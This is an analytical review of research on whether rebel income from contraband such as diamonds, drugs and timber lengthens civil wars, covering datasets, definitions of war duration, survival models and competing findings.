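# Lootable resources, contraband finance and the length of civil wars

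## What is contraband finance, and how is the length of a war measured?

Contraband finance is the income that rebel groups earn from illegal goods, such as cocaine, or from legal goods traded illegally, such as diamonds sold in breach of an embargo. Researchers began studying it seriously in the late 1990s, partly because civil wars last so long. Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, put the median length of civil wars since 1945 at about seven years, against less than three months for wars between states. A government can pay for seven years of fighting out of taxes, but rebels need some other source of money. Researchers in this field suspect that groups with something valuable to sell can keep fighting when poorer groups would have to settle or give up.

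UNITA, the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola, is one of the best-known cases of contraband finance. It fought the Angolan government from 1975, for many years with foreign backing. When the Cold War ended and it lost that backing, it turned to the diamond fields in the country's northeast. *A Rough Trade*, an investigation by the campaigning organisation Global Witness, estimated that UNITA earned at least $3.72 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1998. The estimates are about $600 million a year from 1992 to 1994, $320 million in 1995, $700 million in both 1996 and 1997, and $200 million in 1998, the year the United Nations Security Council banned the purchase of diamonds that lacked a government certificate. Global Witness acknowledged that these figures are approximate. When UNITA signed a ceasefire at the end of March 2002, the South African Press Association's *Blood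 Diamonds Kept War Flowing* (2002) reported that the group had lost most of its territory since 1998 and had kept fighting with the help of illegal diamond sales.

In *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, Ross (2006) found that contraband helped fund seven of the 92 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1988, and eight of the 36 that began after 1988. Insurgents in Colombia and Peru moved into the drug trade in the mid-1980s, and insurgents in Cambodia replaced lost foreign funding with money from gems and timber.

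Statistical findings on whether contraband income lengthens civil wars depend heavily on what researchers count as contraband income and how they decide that a war is over.

### What rebels sell, and how they earn from it

A lootable resource has a high value for its weight, and a few people with simple tools can extract and sell it. Diamonds show why ease of extraction matters as well as price. Primary diamonds lie in deep shafts, and large firms or governments generally control the mines. Secondary diamonds, also called alluvial diamonds, lie near the surface, where small teams of unskilled workers can dig them out. The stones may be equally valuable, but a rebel group can exploit an alluvial field with little more than labour and guns. According to Ross's summary, *A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore 2005) found that secondary diamonds are associated with more ethnic civil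 wars and primary diamonds with fewer. These results concern whether wars happen and do not show how long they last.

Opium and coca are lootable in much the same way as alluvial diamonds. Oil is not, because it is bulky for its price and needs wells, pipelines and skilled staff, but rebels can still use it to fund a war. The National Liberation Army in Colombia earned millions of dollars a year from oil companies that paid to be left alone, and the Islamic State seized oil installations and ran them.

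Contraband is a wider category than lootable goods. Ross counts timber as contraband, although logs are heavy and hard to hide, and in Côte d'Ivoire the rebel Forces Nouvelles earned millions from cocoa, which is legal everywhere. The category is also a matter of judgement. Much of the later work starts from Fearon's *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004). Fearon read the secondary literature on 128 wars and marked 17 in which the rebels relied heavily on producing or trafficking contraband. He left out the Irish Republican Army and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, though some accounts mention drug money in both cases, and he called his evidence tentative.

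Fearon gave each war a single mark for its whole length. For Angola this is awkward, because the war began in 1975 and UNITA turned to gems some fifteen years later, yet all of those earlier years count as part of a contraband war. Walsh, Conrad and colleagues, in *Funding rebellion*, tried to do better with the Rebel Contraband Dataset, published in 2018. Their unit is the dyad, one government paired with one rebel group, and they coded each dyad afresh for every year from 1990 to 2012. They also recorded how the group made its money, under four headings:

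- **Extortion**: the group uses or threatens violence against the people who produce a resource. This usually takes a continuing relationship, as when rebels force miners to dig or shield illegal loggers from the police for a share of the profit.
- **Smuggling**: the group earns money by moving goods secretly out of the area where they originate, or by protecting or coercing those who do.
- **Theft**: the group steals a resource in order to sell it, with no continuing contact with the producers.
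- **Booty futures**: the group sells another party the right to exploit a resource that it has not yet captured, and spends the proceeds on the fighting.

Of the 1,447 dyad-years in the data, 48% involve at least one of the four forms of contraband finance. Smuggling appears in 34%, extortion in 30% and theft in 3%, while booty futures appear in only eight dyad-years. Opium is the most common single resource, at 16% of dyad-years, followed by timber at 12%. Alluvial diamonds appear in about 5%.

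The correlation between extortion and smuggling is only 0.31, even though a group that controls a mine has goods to move. Many groups extort money from producers and leave transport to outside buyers, while others smuggle goods without controlling the areas that produce them. Hezbollah, based in Lebanon, made money by smuggling diamonds out of Sierra Leone. UNITA's control of its mining areas is a textbook case of extortion, although its diamonds also had to be moved out of the country. Testing whether the two methods affect the length of a war differently requires data that record them separately.

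The coding has weaknesses. Walsh and colleagues often found no reliable estimate of how much a rebel group earned, so the main variables record only whether a group had a significant source of funds. Two student coders worked on each case, then resolved their differences in a meeting with two senior colleagues. The team did not calculate a formal measure of how often the coders agreed.

### When a war starts and when it stops

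Fearon's list covers 1945 to 1999. To be included, a conflict between a state and an organised group had to kill at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year, with at least 100 dead on each side. The last condition excludes massacres of people who could not resist effectively.

The main alternative comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which publishes a dataset jointly with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Its coders record a conflict in any calendar year in which fighting between a government and a named opposition group, over territory or control of the government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths. *Armed Conflict 1946–2001* (Gleditsch, Wallensteen and colleagues 2002) extended the series back to 1946 and compared it with the older Correlates of War data, which use a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. The lower Uppsala threshold includes many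 small conflicts. Using the Uppsala measure, *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, including wars between states, the most since 1946. Fearon's count of civil wars peaked at 44 in 1994, but the two counts use different criteria, so the difference between them does not show a trend.

Whether a conflict meets the yearly threshold of 25 deaths can depend on when the deaths occur and how they are divided among rebel groups. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, gives the example of a conflict that kills 30 people. If they die between June and September, the year counts as a year of conflict. If they die between November and February, and neither calendar year reaches 25, the conflict does not appear in the data. The threshold also applies to each dyad separately, so two rebel groups whose fights with the government each kill 20 people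 in a year are both left out, while one group whose fight kills 25 is included. A single event can be enough to meet the threshold, as the Omagh bombing was for Northern Ireland in 1998.

Start dates are uncertain too. In Eritrea the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the toll did not reach 25 in a calendar year until three years later. The Uppsala data include both dates, and the choice between them changes the measured length of the war by three years.

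The end of a war is harder to define. Fearon counted a war as over at a military victory, a wholesale demobilisation, or a truce or peace agreement followed by at least two years of peace. In the Uppsala data, an episode of conflict ends when an active year is followed by a year with fewer than 25 battle deaths, and a new episode begins if the killing picks up again later. A hypothetical rebellion might run from 1980 to 1999 and kill hundreds of people every year except 1990, when the rebels regroup without signing any agreement and only twenty people die. Fearon's rules would count this as one war of twenty years, while the Uppsala rules would count it as two episodes, the first lasting ten years and the second nine.

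The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) describes the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria, whose conflict ends in the data in 2003 under the heading "low activity". The group carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005, and its remaining members later joined al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, which was still fighting in 2010. Low activity may mean that the army has almost won, or that the rebels are exploring talks, reorganising or fighting one another. The heading does not distinguish between these.

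Fearon's approach also has a weakness, because many wars have no yearly death counts. Compilers of war lists have therefore tended to use formal agreements to mark a war's end, but rebellions like those in the southern Philippines or northeast India can go quiet for several years without an agreement, which makes their end dates hard to set. Fearon thought that some of these cases would always be contestable, and recommended flagging them and checking whether the results hold under a different coding. PRIO's *Onset and Duration of Intrastate Conflict* makes this kind of check easy by providing versions that require two, five or eight quiet years before renewed fighting counts as a new conflict.

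Global Witness divides the fighting in Angola after independence into a war from 1975 to 1991 and another from 1992 to 1994, followed by an uneasy period of broken ceasefires. Fearon counts a single war of 25 years, unfinished when his data end, because he treats a truce as the end of a war only if two years of peace follow. Neither truce met that condition, since the 1991 peace collapsed after the 1992 election and localised fighting continued after the 1994 agreement.

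The choice of rule matters especially for contraband. Data built on the Uppsala rule measure how long a group keeps killing at a certain rate, which is not quite the same as how long a dispute stays unresolved. A group with steady income might keep killing 25 people a year through its bad years, while a poor group with an equally unresolved dispute falls below that number and drops out of the data.

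### Wars that have not finished

Even with perfect dates, we can't know the full length of wars that are still going when the data end. Statisticians call these observations censored. If a war began in 1990 and was still under way when the data ended in 1999, we know only that it lasted at least nine years.

In Fearon's data, 25 of the 128 wars are censored, meaning they were unfinished when the data ended. Treating their recorded lengths as complete gives a median of 5.5 years and a mean of 8.8. Both figures are too low, because all 25 wars lasted longer than recorded. Leaving these wars out would make the estimates worse, since they include the six longest in the data. Fearon instead fitted a statistical curve that treats each censored war's recorded length as a minimum, and got a median of 7.1 years and a mean of 11.1. The correction affects contraband wars most, because 10 of the 17 were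 unfinished.

The simplest tool for such data is the survival curve, which plots the share of wars still going after one year, two years and so on. Researchers usually draw it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each war for as long as it is observed. Suppose ten wars begin and two end in the first year, so 80% survive. The data for one of the remaining eight stop at that point. Of the seven still observed in the second year, one ends, so six-sevenths survive that year. The curve then stands at 0.80 × 6/7, or about 69%. Treating the censored war as if it ended when its data stopped would give 60%.

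The curve depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a war still going on ends in a given year. If this chance is the same every year, the average length is one divided by it, a result that Fearon and Laitin use in their model of how civil wars end. A war with a 20% chance of ending each year lasts 1/0.20 = 5 years on average. The median is lower because a few very long wars pull up the mean. Of such wars, 51% outlast their third year and 41% their fourth. Fearon's corrected figures are skewed in the same way, and his mean of 11.1 years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 9% a year.

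A war's hazard of ending need not be constant. The Weibull model, one of the two standard models, assumes that the hazard is proportional to *t* raised to the power *p* − 1, where *t* is the age of the war. The hazard is constant if *p* is 1, rises as the war ages if *p* is above 1, and falls if *p* is below 1. In Fearon's data as a whole, wars become slightly less likely to end with each passing year. But when he accounts for five characteristics, including contraband funding and whether the war grew out of a coup or revolution, *p* is 1.21, which means the hazard rises. The likely reason for the reversal is that coup wars end quickly, so the wars still going after many years are increasingly of the kinds that tend to last. The hazard for the whole group can therefore fall even while each war's own hazard rises.

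The Weibull model is convenient because it gives estimates of mean and median length even for types of war that have mostly not finished. But those estimates depend on the assumed curve, which may extend well beyond the observed durations.

The Cox model avoids assuming a curve. It leaves the baseline hazard free to take any shape, and estimates only how each characteristic multiplies it:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*)

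Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard at age *t*, *x* is a characteristic (for example, 1 if the rebels smuggle and 0 if they do not), and *β* is its coefficient. In effect, each time a war ends, the analyst compares it with all the wars still going at the same age. The main assumption is that the multiplier stays the same throughout a war. Fearon preferred the Weibull because this method gives no average lengths by itself, but he ran both and got almost identical results.

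The two kinds of coefficient in this literature are read in opposite directions. Fearon's Weibull figures multiply the length of a war, so his 2.6 for contraband means wars last more than twice as long. Cox coefficients act on the chance that a war ends, so a negative number means a longer war.

*Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (Conrad, Greene and colleagues, 2019) applies a Cox model to 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009, of which 162 had ended under the Uppsala definition, which counts low activity as an ending. When the model includes smuggling but not extortion, the coefficient on smuggling is −0.61. Since exp(−0.61) is about 0.54, a conflict in which the rebels smuggle has, other things equal, about 54% of the usual chance of ending in any year. For a war with a 20% chance of ending each year, that lowers the chance to about 10.9% and raises the average length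 from 5 years to 1/0.109, or about 9.2 years.

This rough conversion assumes a constant hazard. It also treats the Cox hazard as a yearly chance, though it is strictly a rate at each instant; a more careful calculation gives 8.8 years. The uncertainty in the coefficient is much larger than this difference. With a standard error of 0.18, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.38 to 0.77, which gives an average of between 6.5 and 13 years for the same war.

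## Do wars last longer when rebels sell drugs, gems or other contraband?

Wars do last longer on average, according to most studies of resources that rebels can reach themselves. Fearon estimated that wars in which rebels sell contraband last about 2.6 times as long as comparable wars, and later work on gems, oil and gas inside war zones found that wars last about twice as long where these are present. Studies of a whole country's mineral wealth mostly find no link between that wealth and how long its wars last, though one finds that diamonds and oil shorten them.

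### The 17 contraband wars

Fearon sorted his 128 wars by length and, without starting from a theory about contraband, looked for features shared by the shortest wars and features shared by the longest. Wars that grew out of coups and revolutions or followed the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe were short, and anti-colonial wars were somewhat shorter than average. Many of the long wars were what he called "sons of the soil" conflicts, in which a minority on a country's periphery fights settlers from the dominant group over land, or fights the state over local fuel and minerals. Wars in which the rebels relied heavily on contraband also tended to be long. Colombia's war, which cocaine helped to fund, had lasted 37 years by 2000.

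The size of the gap depends heavily on the method of comparison. These three sets of figures all come from the same 128 wars:

| Mean length in years | Contraband wars | Other wars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 16.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Weibull estimate | 48.2 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Weibull estimate, adjusted for other characteristics | 25.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 |

Combining Ross's simple averages gives almost exactly Fearon's uncorrected mean for all wars, so Ross seems to have treated wars still going in 1999 as if they had ended then. This lowers the average for contraband wars, most of which were unfinished.

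The Weibull estimates, which allow for unfinished wars, give a median length of 28.1 years for contraband wars and 6.0 for the rest. I would not put much weight on the estimated mean of 48.2 years for contraband wars, because so few of them had ended that the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve after the data stop. A Weibull curve with that median and mean implies that about 30% of contraband wars last more than 55 years, longer than the whole period Fearon studied.

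The adjusted estimate is fairer because it compares a war with contraband funding to one without, when neither has any of Fearon's four other characteristics: a coup or revolution, a location in Eastern Europe, a sons-of-the-soil conflict, or rebel territory cut off from the capital by sea or a foreign country. The gap narrows partly because the unadjusted comparison group includes many coup and post-communist wars, which were short for other reasons. Four of the contraband wars were also sons-of-the-soil wars and might well have been long anyway.

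Even the adjusted figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the mean length of a contraband war is 12.7 to 49.8 years, compared with 7.7 to 12.5 years for a war with none of the five characteristics. Given Fearon's t-statistic of 2.76, the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5. Only seven of the contraband wars had ended, so there was little evidence of how quickly such wars end, and judging two or three of them differently could change the estimate noticeably.

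Fearon tested other possible explanations by adding ethnic diversity, income, population, democracy, the annual death toll and whether the war was an ethnic one, one at a time, and the multiplier for contraband stayed between about 2.5 and 2.7. Income had no statistically significant link with duration in these models, but Fearon suggested that poverty might still matter indirectly, by making contraband funding and sons-of-the-soil rebellions more likely.

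A more serious problem is that Fearon found the pattern and tested it on the same wars. Anyone who sorts 128 wars by length and searches for common features will find some, including a few that occur by chance, and an ordinary significance test doesn't account for the search. Fearon acknowledged that large and significant estimates were unsurprising for variables he had picked because they seemed related to duration. In retrospect, he thought he should have set aside a random third or half of the wars, looked for patterns in the rest, and then checked those patterns on the wars he had held back. His significance tests are therefore more useful for comparing the five patterns with one another than for judging whether each would appear in a new set of wars.

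The way Fearon coded contraband may also have pushed the estimate up. He presumably knew how long each war had lasted when he decided whether its rebels relied on contraband. Historians have probably also written more about the finances of a thirty-year rebellion than about those of one that collapsed in six months, so contraband funding is easier to miss in a short war.

Ross re-estimated Fearon's model and got a contraband coefficient of −1.044. The figures in his table must be coefficients, although he labels them hazard ratios, because a hazard ratio cannot be negative. Since exp(−1.044) is about 0.35, a contraband war is roughly 35% as likely to end at any given age as an otherwise similar war without contraband. Fearon's own result is close to this. His estimate multiplies duration by 2.56, which, with his Weibull shape of 1.21, multiplies the hazard by 2.56^(−1.21), or about 0.32.

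Ross used Fearon's list of wars, so his replication cannot show that the pattern holds beyond that list. It does show that the result does not depend on a few extreme cases or on one choice of model. The results changed little when Ross switched between the Cox and Weibull methods, added variables for world regions, and dropped each of the other variables in turn. They also held when he removed the three longest contraband wars, in Burma, Colombia and India. He still doubted that contraband made the wars longer, since long wars also give rebels more time to get into the trade.

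### Minerals in the country and minerals in the war zone

Ross found no sign that civil wars last longer in countries that produce a lot of oil or diamonds, although one might expect this if resource money keeps rebels fighting. He replaced the contraband variable with two measures of wealth per person: a country's income from fuel after extraction costs and the value of its diamond output, both averaged over the years of the war. He also separated onshore from offshore fuel and primary from secondary diamonds. Across 90 wars, none of these measures had a statistically significant link with duration. Yes-or-no indicators for the two kinds of diamond were not significant either, across 111 wars. Ross also reports that Sambanis's 2004 work found generally no correlation between being a major oil exporter and the length of a country's civil wars.

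These null results are only weak evidence against an effect. The coefficient for producing secondary (alluvial) diamonds, the kind that small teams can dig, was −0.579. That corresponds to a cut of about 44% in a war's chance of ending, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of about 79% to an increase of nearly 50%. Ross's data therefore can neither confirm nor rule out a large effect of alluvial diamonds on duration.

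Buhaug and Lujala (2005) pointed out in *Accounting for Scale* that most civil wars take place in small parts of a country, yet researchers had relied almost entirely on figures for whole countries. In national figures, a rebellion in a forested border province gets the same diamond score as one on top of the diamond fields in the same country. Buhaug and Lujala used mapping software to measure terrain and resources in the conflict area itself. According to Ross, the link between gemstones and long wars then became both larger and statistically more secure.

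Lujala (2010), in *The Spoils of Nature*, took this further with data on the locations of gemstones, oil and gas around the world. She recorded whether deposits lay inside the conflict zone and overlapped with the fighting in time. Where they did, conflicts lasted about twice as long. Secondary diamonds and other gemstones lengthened conflicts, while primary diamonds were only weakly related to duration, as one would expect if what matters is whether rebels can get at the stones. The presence of resources in the country as a whole had no effect on duration.

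Lujala argued that if oil or diamonds prolonged wars by corrupting the state or weakening its institutions, deposits far from the fighting should matter about as much as those inside the conflict zone. Only the nearby deposits seem to matter, so she concluded that resources prolong wars mainly through their effect on the rebels. I find this reasonable, but it relies on taking a failure to find a country-level effect as evidence that there is none. Ross's wide interval for secondary diamonds is a reason to be careful about that inference.

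Buhaug, Gates and Lujala (2009), in *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, combined precise conflict dates with data on where each conflict took place. Conflicts lasted substantially longer in regions with valuable minerals, but also when they were far from the government's main stronghold or along remote international borders. Mines and drug crops are often in remote places, so a study that left out distance could easily attribute longer wars to minerals when the real cause is the difficulty of getting an army there.

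How long a civil war lasts also depends on its aim. In Lujala's data, conflicts over control of the government averaged five years, and secessionist conflicts more than nine. Ross found that oil and other minerals tend to encourage separatist wars in the regions that have them. Of 22 separatist conflicts that began in petroleum-producing states between 1960 and 1999, 13 were in regions that had some of the petroleum. Oil could therefore lengthen wars partly by making secessionist wars more common. A statistical model that compares only wars with the same aim would miss this part of oil's effect, and a model that ignores the aim would combine it with the effect of rebel finance.

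Lujala's most surprising finding was that conflicts lasted longer when the war zone contained oil or gas deposits, whether or not production had begun. Rebels cannot smuggle or tax the output of an untapped field, so ordinary contraband income cannot explain the result for those deposits. Lujala suggested that rebels may be willing to fight for a long time if the prize is large enough, or that they may sell booty futures, the rights to resources they expect to capture. The second explanation probably explains little, since such sales are rare in the data that Walsh and colleagues collected. The doubling for oil and gas therefore includes any effect that the prospect of future wealth has on the willingness to fight, as well as any effect of contraband finance.

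### What happens when export prices change

A country's dependence on mineral exports may be a result of its wars, because fighting drives out manufacturing and leaves mining as a larger share of the remaining economy. World prices, however, mostly change for reasons unrelated to any one civil war. If wars tend to last longer when prices rise and end when prices fall, that is stronger evidence that the money prolongs them.

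Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, found that in large civil wars between 1960 and 2000, a fall in the prices of the primary commodities (raw or barely processed goods) that a country exports tended to shorten its war. Collier and Hoeffler (2012), in *High-value natural resources, development, and conflict*, later estimated that if a country's primary commodity exports were worth 30% of GDP when the war began, a lasting 10% rise in the world price of the export would lengthen the war by 12%. This would add about ten months to a war that would otherwise last seven years.

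Thirty per cent of GDP is high. *On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom 2001), an earlier working paper of the same name, put the average share in its sample at about 13.5%, so the effect in a typical war should be smaller. Collier and colleagues also found that the share itself did not predict duration. Countries with wars of four years or less had a slightly higher average share (14.5%) than the whole sample. None of the variables from their model of how civil wars begin, which include commodity exports, was statistically significant in explaining the length of 52 wars.

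A country's dependence on commodity exports at the start of a war did little to predict how long the war would last, but later changes in the prices of those exports did seem to matter. These findings are compatible because dependence and price changes are different things. The price result therefore doesn't support the simpler claim that commodity-rich countries have longer wars.

The price test misses much contraband because it covers only the goods a country exports officially, which include coffee and copper but not cocaine and heroin. Ross complained that studies based on primary commodity exports also omitted diamonds and other gemstones. A rise in the coffee price may give rebels more to extort from farmers, but it also gives the government more export revenue. Wars can also affect prices. Ross notes that turmoil in oil-producing states, or even the expectation of it, can drive up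 the price of oil. This could distort the estimates for a major oil producer, though it is unlikely to matter for a small coffee exporter.

Collier and colleagues used their 2004 results to compare three views of rebellion: as an investment that pays off after the war, as a business that pays during it, and as a mistake caused by military overconfidence. They judged the evidence incompatible with the investment view and consistent with the other two. Lujala's result for untapped oil suggests that the investment view has some merit, because a field that produces nothing during the war can reward rebels mainly after it ends. I don't think either study settles this. Rebels in an oil-bearing region may care a great deal about a future state of their own, while a group that lives off a mine may care mostly about this year's income, and averages across all wars will blur the difference.

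The Collier papers also show how easily results in this field can change. In the 2001 working paper, neither inequality nor political repression at the start of a war had any effect on its length, but in the 2004 article, high inequality was one of the main characteristics that lengthened wars. Both versions of the study cover large civil wars from 1960 to about 2000. The change is a reason for caution about any single coefficient, including the one for prices.

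### Evidence that resources can shorten wars

Macartan Humphreys's 2005 study is the most direct challenge to the idea that resources prolong wars. Humphreys measured each country's oil and diamond production per person and, according to Ross's summary, found that both tended to shorten wars. Diamonds seemed to do this by making it easier for one side to win outright.

Who gets the money could explain this result. National production figures don't show which side controls the mines or wells. The income may help the stronger side, often the government, finish the war, but it may also keep the weaker side from defeat. A set of countries where governments hold most of the mineral wealth could therefore have shorter wars, even if every rebel group with its own diamond field fought for longer.

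Rebels can also grow strong enough to win or force a settlement. Buhaug and colleagues found that conflicts were more likely to end quickly when the rebels had greater military capacity. Contraband money might therefore shorten some wars, if the rebels use it to become a serious threat, and lengthen others, if it only keeps a weak group alive. Fearon's contraband multiplier averages over both kinds of war. It is well above one, which suggests that contraband more often lengthened the wars among his 17 cases.

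The disagreement between Humphreys and Ross over diamonds may come partly from their data. Humphreys measured diamond production by volume, but diamonds vary enormously in quality. In 2001 a carat from Ghana, which mostly produces industrial stones, was worth about $25, while a carat from Namibia was worth $215. Ross started from Humphreys's figures, added five producing countries and converted volumes into values. He found that diamonds had no effect on duration in either direction. He also used Fearon's list of wars and control variables, so the change from volume to value may not be the only reason their results differ. Humphreys's finding is still a good reason not to assume that resource wealth always prolongs war, whoever holds it.

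### Why the choice of measure matters so much

Differences in which situations the measures cover explain much of this disagreement. The table applies three of the measures to simple hypothetical cases. A "yes" means that the war would count as having the resource in question under that study's measure.

| Situation | Fearon: rebels rely on contraband | Lujala: gems, oil or gas in the war zone | Ross: fuel and diamond output of the whole country |
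|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels live off opium in a country with no minerals | Yes | No | No |
| Rebels dig alluvial diamonds where they fight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An untapped oil field lies under the fighting | No | Yes | No |
| The army holds a working oil field inside the war zone | No | Yes | Yes |
| The government runs an oil field far from the fighting | No | No | Yes |

The three studies agree only about rebels who mine diamonds where they fight. Ross's country-level figures group those rebels with rebels who never get near the government's oil, so averaging could easily hide a strong effect among the diamond miners. An opium-funded war in a country without minerals scores zero on the same figures, although it is plainly a contraband war. Ross thought Fearon's contraband variable suited the question better than his own measures, because it identifies resources that the rebels control and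 covers narcotics, timber and gems other than diamonds.

Location is a compromise between these two approaches. Its main advantage is that geology does not depend on how a rebel group performs, whereas a historian's judgement that rebels "relied on" contraband might. But rebels cannot necessarily use a mine inside the war zone, and the measure omits drug crops. War zones can also change. Ross cites 2002 work by Buhaug and Gates that found that zones tend to be larger where there are mineral deposits, and a longer war has more time to spread to a diamond field.

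I think there is fairly good evidence that wars last longer when rebels can exploit the resource, mainly because Fearon and Lujala reached similar figures with quite different measures. Their studies were not fully independent, since both drew on many of the same conflicts, and neither shows that the income prolonged the wars. There is only poor evidence that a country's oil or diamonds lengthen its wars regardless of who controls them.

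The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The smuggling coefficient of −0.61 from Conrad and colleagues implies a smaller effect than the older coefficient of −1.044 for Fearon's contraband wars. But the 95% interval around the older coefficient includes the newer one. Across that interval, a contraband war has from about 16% to 78% of the usual chance of ending.

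## Does it matter whether rebels smuggle or extort?

Whether rebels smuggle or extort may affect how long wars last, but the evidence is weak. Conrad and colleagues found that wars last longer when rebels smuggle natural resources, and found no clear effect of extortion after accounting for smuggling. But their estimates are too imprecise to show that smuggling lengthens wars more than extortion does.

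### Two kinds of rebel strength

Money should make rebels stronger, but strong rebels tend to fight short wars. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) distinguishes two kinds of strength to explain why weak groups can last for decades. Power to target is the ability to inflict serious losses on the government. A group with a lot of it may win outright or force concessions, and either way the war ends fairly soon. Power to resist is the ability to survive government attack, whether or not the group can win. The FARC in Colombia could not capture significant cities, but it had enough power to resist that the army could not drive it out of the countryside. A government has little reason to make concessions to such a group, which in turn has little reason to disarm without them.

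Cunningham and colleagues tested whether rebel strength and control of territory were related to how long wars lasted, using 404 pairs of governments and rebel groups since 1945. At any given time, a war was about three times as likely to end if the rebels were stronger than the government as if they were weaker. If the rebels held territory, which was the study's measure of power to resist, the war was about 62% as likely to end as if they held none.

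Contraband money should shorten wars if it makes rebels as strong as the army. Conrad and colleagues suggested that resource income can instead increase rebels' power to resist, depending on how they earn it.

A smuggling network is hard to shut down because it has no fixed site. When government troops and international peacekeepers retook northern Mali in 2013, al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb could move its smuggling elsewhere. Smugglers can also switch goods, so a seizure or a fall in the price of one good hurts them less. They don't need to control a producing area. Burundi's National Council for the Defense of Democracy never gained control of the country's coffee industry, but it earned significant income by smuggling coffee out of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

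Extortion ties rebels to places such as mines, which the government can easily find and wants to retake. When the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone regained their diamond areas in the early 2000s, the rebels there lost a key source of income. Rebels who extort farmers can't quickly switch crops either, since coffee and cocoa take years to bear fruit. Conrad and colleagues therefore predicted that smuggling would lengthen wars but that extortion would not, because rebels who extort are more exposed to attack, which would offset the benefit of the money.

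One difficulty with this argument is that groups that extort are more likely to hold territory than groups that smuggle (61% against 26% in the data Tominaga and Lee (2021) used in *When Disasters Hit Civil Wars*). By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, extorting groups should therefore have more power to resist. But Conrad and colleagues were thinking mainly of mobility, which neither study measured directly.

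### What counts as income

Conrad and colleagues took their data on rebel income from the Rebel Contraband Dataset. It covers 26 named resources, from opium and gold to zinc and cocoa, and has five catch-all categories for the rest. The coders recorded a group's methods separately for each resource, using reports by the United Nations and non-governmental organisations, news coverage, books and academic articles.

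Walsh and colleagues generally counted a method only if there was reasonably strong evidence that it supplied a significant fraction of the group's funding, though they set no percentage. They marked activities that probably earned a group more than $5 million in a year, and recorded how certain the coders were so that researchers can drop doubtful cases. When the team was unsure whether an activity had taken place, they tended to leave it out, so the data probably omit more real income than they wrongly include.

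M23, a rebel group in the eastern Congo, shows how hard the coding can be. Walsh and colleagues write that it operated among rich mineral deposits but never controlled the mines, and relied on outside support and crime instead. But their table of Congolese groups lists M23 as earning money from gold, coltan, tin ore and ivory in 2012, through extortion and smuggling. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless M23 profited from the trade without controlling the mines.

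Walsh and colleagues compared their dataset with Fearon's older list and, in all but one of the cases compared, also found that the rebels earned money from drugs or gems. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood had found no significant link between gems or drugs in a conflict area and the number of civilians that rebels killed. When Walsh and colleagues reran that analysis with their own measure, which records actual income, groups with resource income killed about 2.3 times as many civilians as otherwise similar groups.

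Separate variables cover crimes that do not involve natural resources, such as kidnapping, bank robbery and charging travellers at roadblocks. At least one of these crimes appears in 53% of dyad-years, more than the share with resource income. A group without resource income may therefore still earn substantial illegal income, which complicates any comparison between groups with and without contraband.

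### Longer wars, but no more victories

Conrad and colleagues studied 586 dyad-years from 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009. Conflicts lasted 2.9 years on average when the rebels earned no significant income from natural resources, 5.7 years when they did, and 6.1 years when they smuggled.

These averages do not account for other differences between the wars. The Cox models adjust for the rebels' territory and their capacity to recruit and get arms, for coups and foreign intervention, and for several characteristics of the country. The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that a war ends, relative to an otherwise similar war without that income, or with one fewer resource.

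| Rebel income | Coefficient (standard error) | Relative chance of ending |
|---|---|---|
| Any natural resource | −0.55 (0.17) | 58% |
| Smuggling, without extortion in the model | −0.61 (0.18) | 54% |
| Extortion, without smuggling in the model | −0.46 (0.22) | 63% |
| Smuggling, with both in the model | −0.53 (0.18) | 59% |
| Extortion, with both in the model | −0.25 (0.22) | 78% |
| Each extra resource smuggled | −0.37 (0.10) | 69% |
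| Each extra resource extorted | −0.16 (0.09) | 85% |

Extortion is statistically significant when the model leaves out smuggling, but not when it includes both. Some groups do both, so the first estimate probably includes part of the effect of smuggling. The number of different resources that rebels smuggle also seems to matter. On these figures, a war in which they smuggle three resources has about a third of the usual chance of ending. The main results also held when Conrad and colleagues adjusted for the distance between the fighting and the capital, which matters because remote wars tend to be long anyway.

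The article's text puts smuggling at 29% of dyad-years and extortion at 38%, but its first table reverses these figures. The table is probably right, since smuggling is also more common than extortion in the full dataset.

Smuggling made wars less likely to end through low activity. It had no significant link with victory by either side or with peace agreements. Conrad and colleagues took this as support for their argument, because a group with more power to resist should last longer without winning more often. But the result could also mean only that smuggling money kept the fighting above the Uppsala threshold of 25 deaths a year.

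The study may also have mismeasured the length of older wars. The longest conflict in its data lasts about twenty years, which is the whole period studied, yet Colombia's war was already decades old in 1990. The study therefore seems to count older wars as starting in 1990. Several of these, including those in Colombia and Burma, were contraband wars that had already proved hard to end. Counting them as new would tend to exaggerate the effect of contraband.

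### Is smuggling really different from extortion?

Conrad and colleagues concluded that smuggling drives the link between resources and long wars, because smuggling was statistically significant in the joint model and extortion was not. But two estimates can differ in significance without being clearly different from each other.

The gap between the coefficients in the joint model is 0.53 − 0.25 = 0.28. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.18² + 0.22²), also about 0.28. If smuggling and extortion had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because groups that smuggle are also more likely to extort, which makes it harder to separate the two effects.

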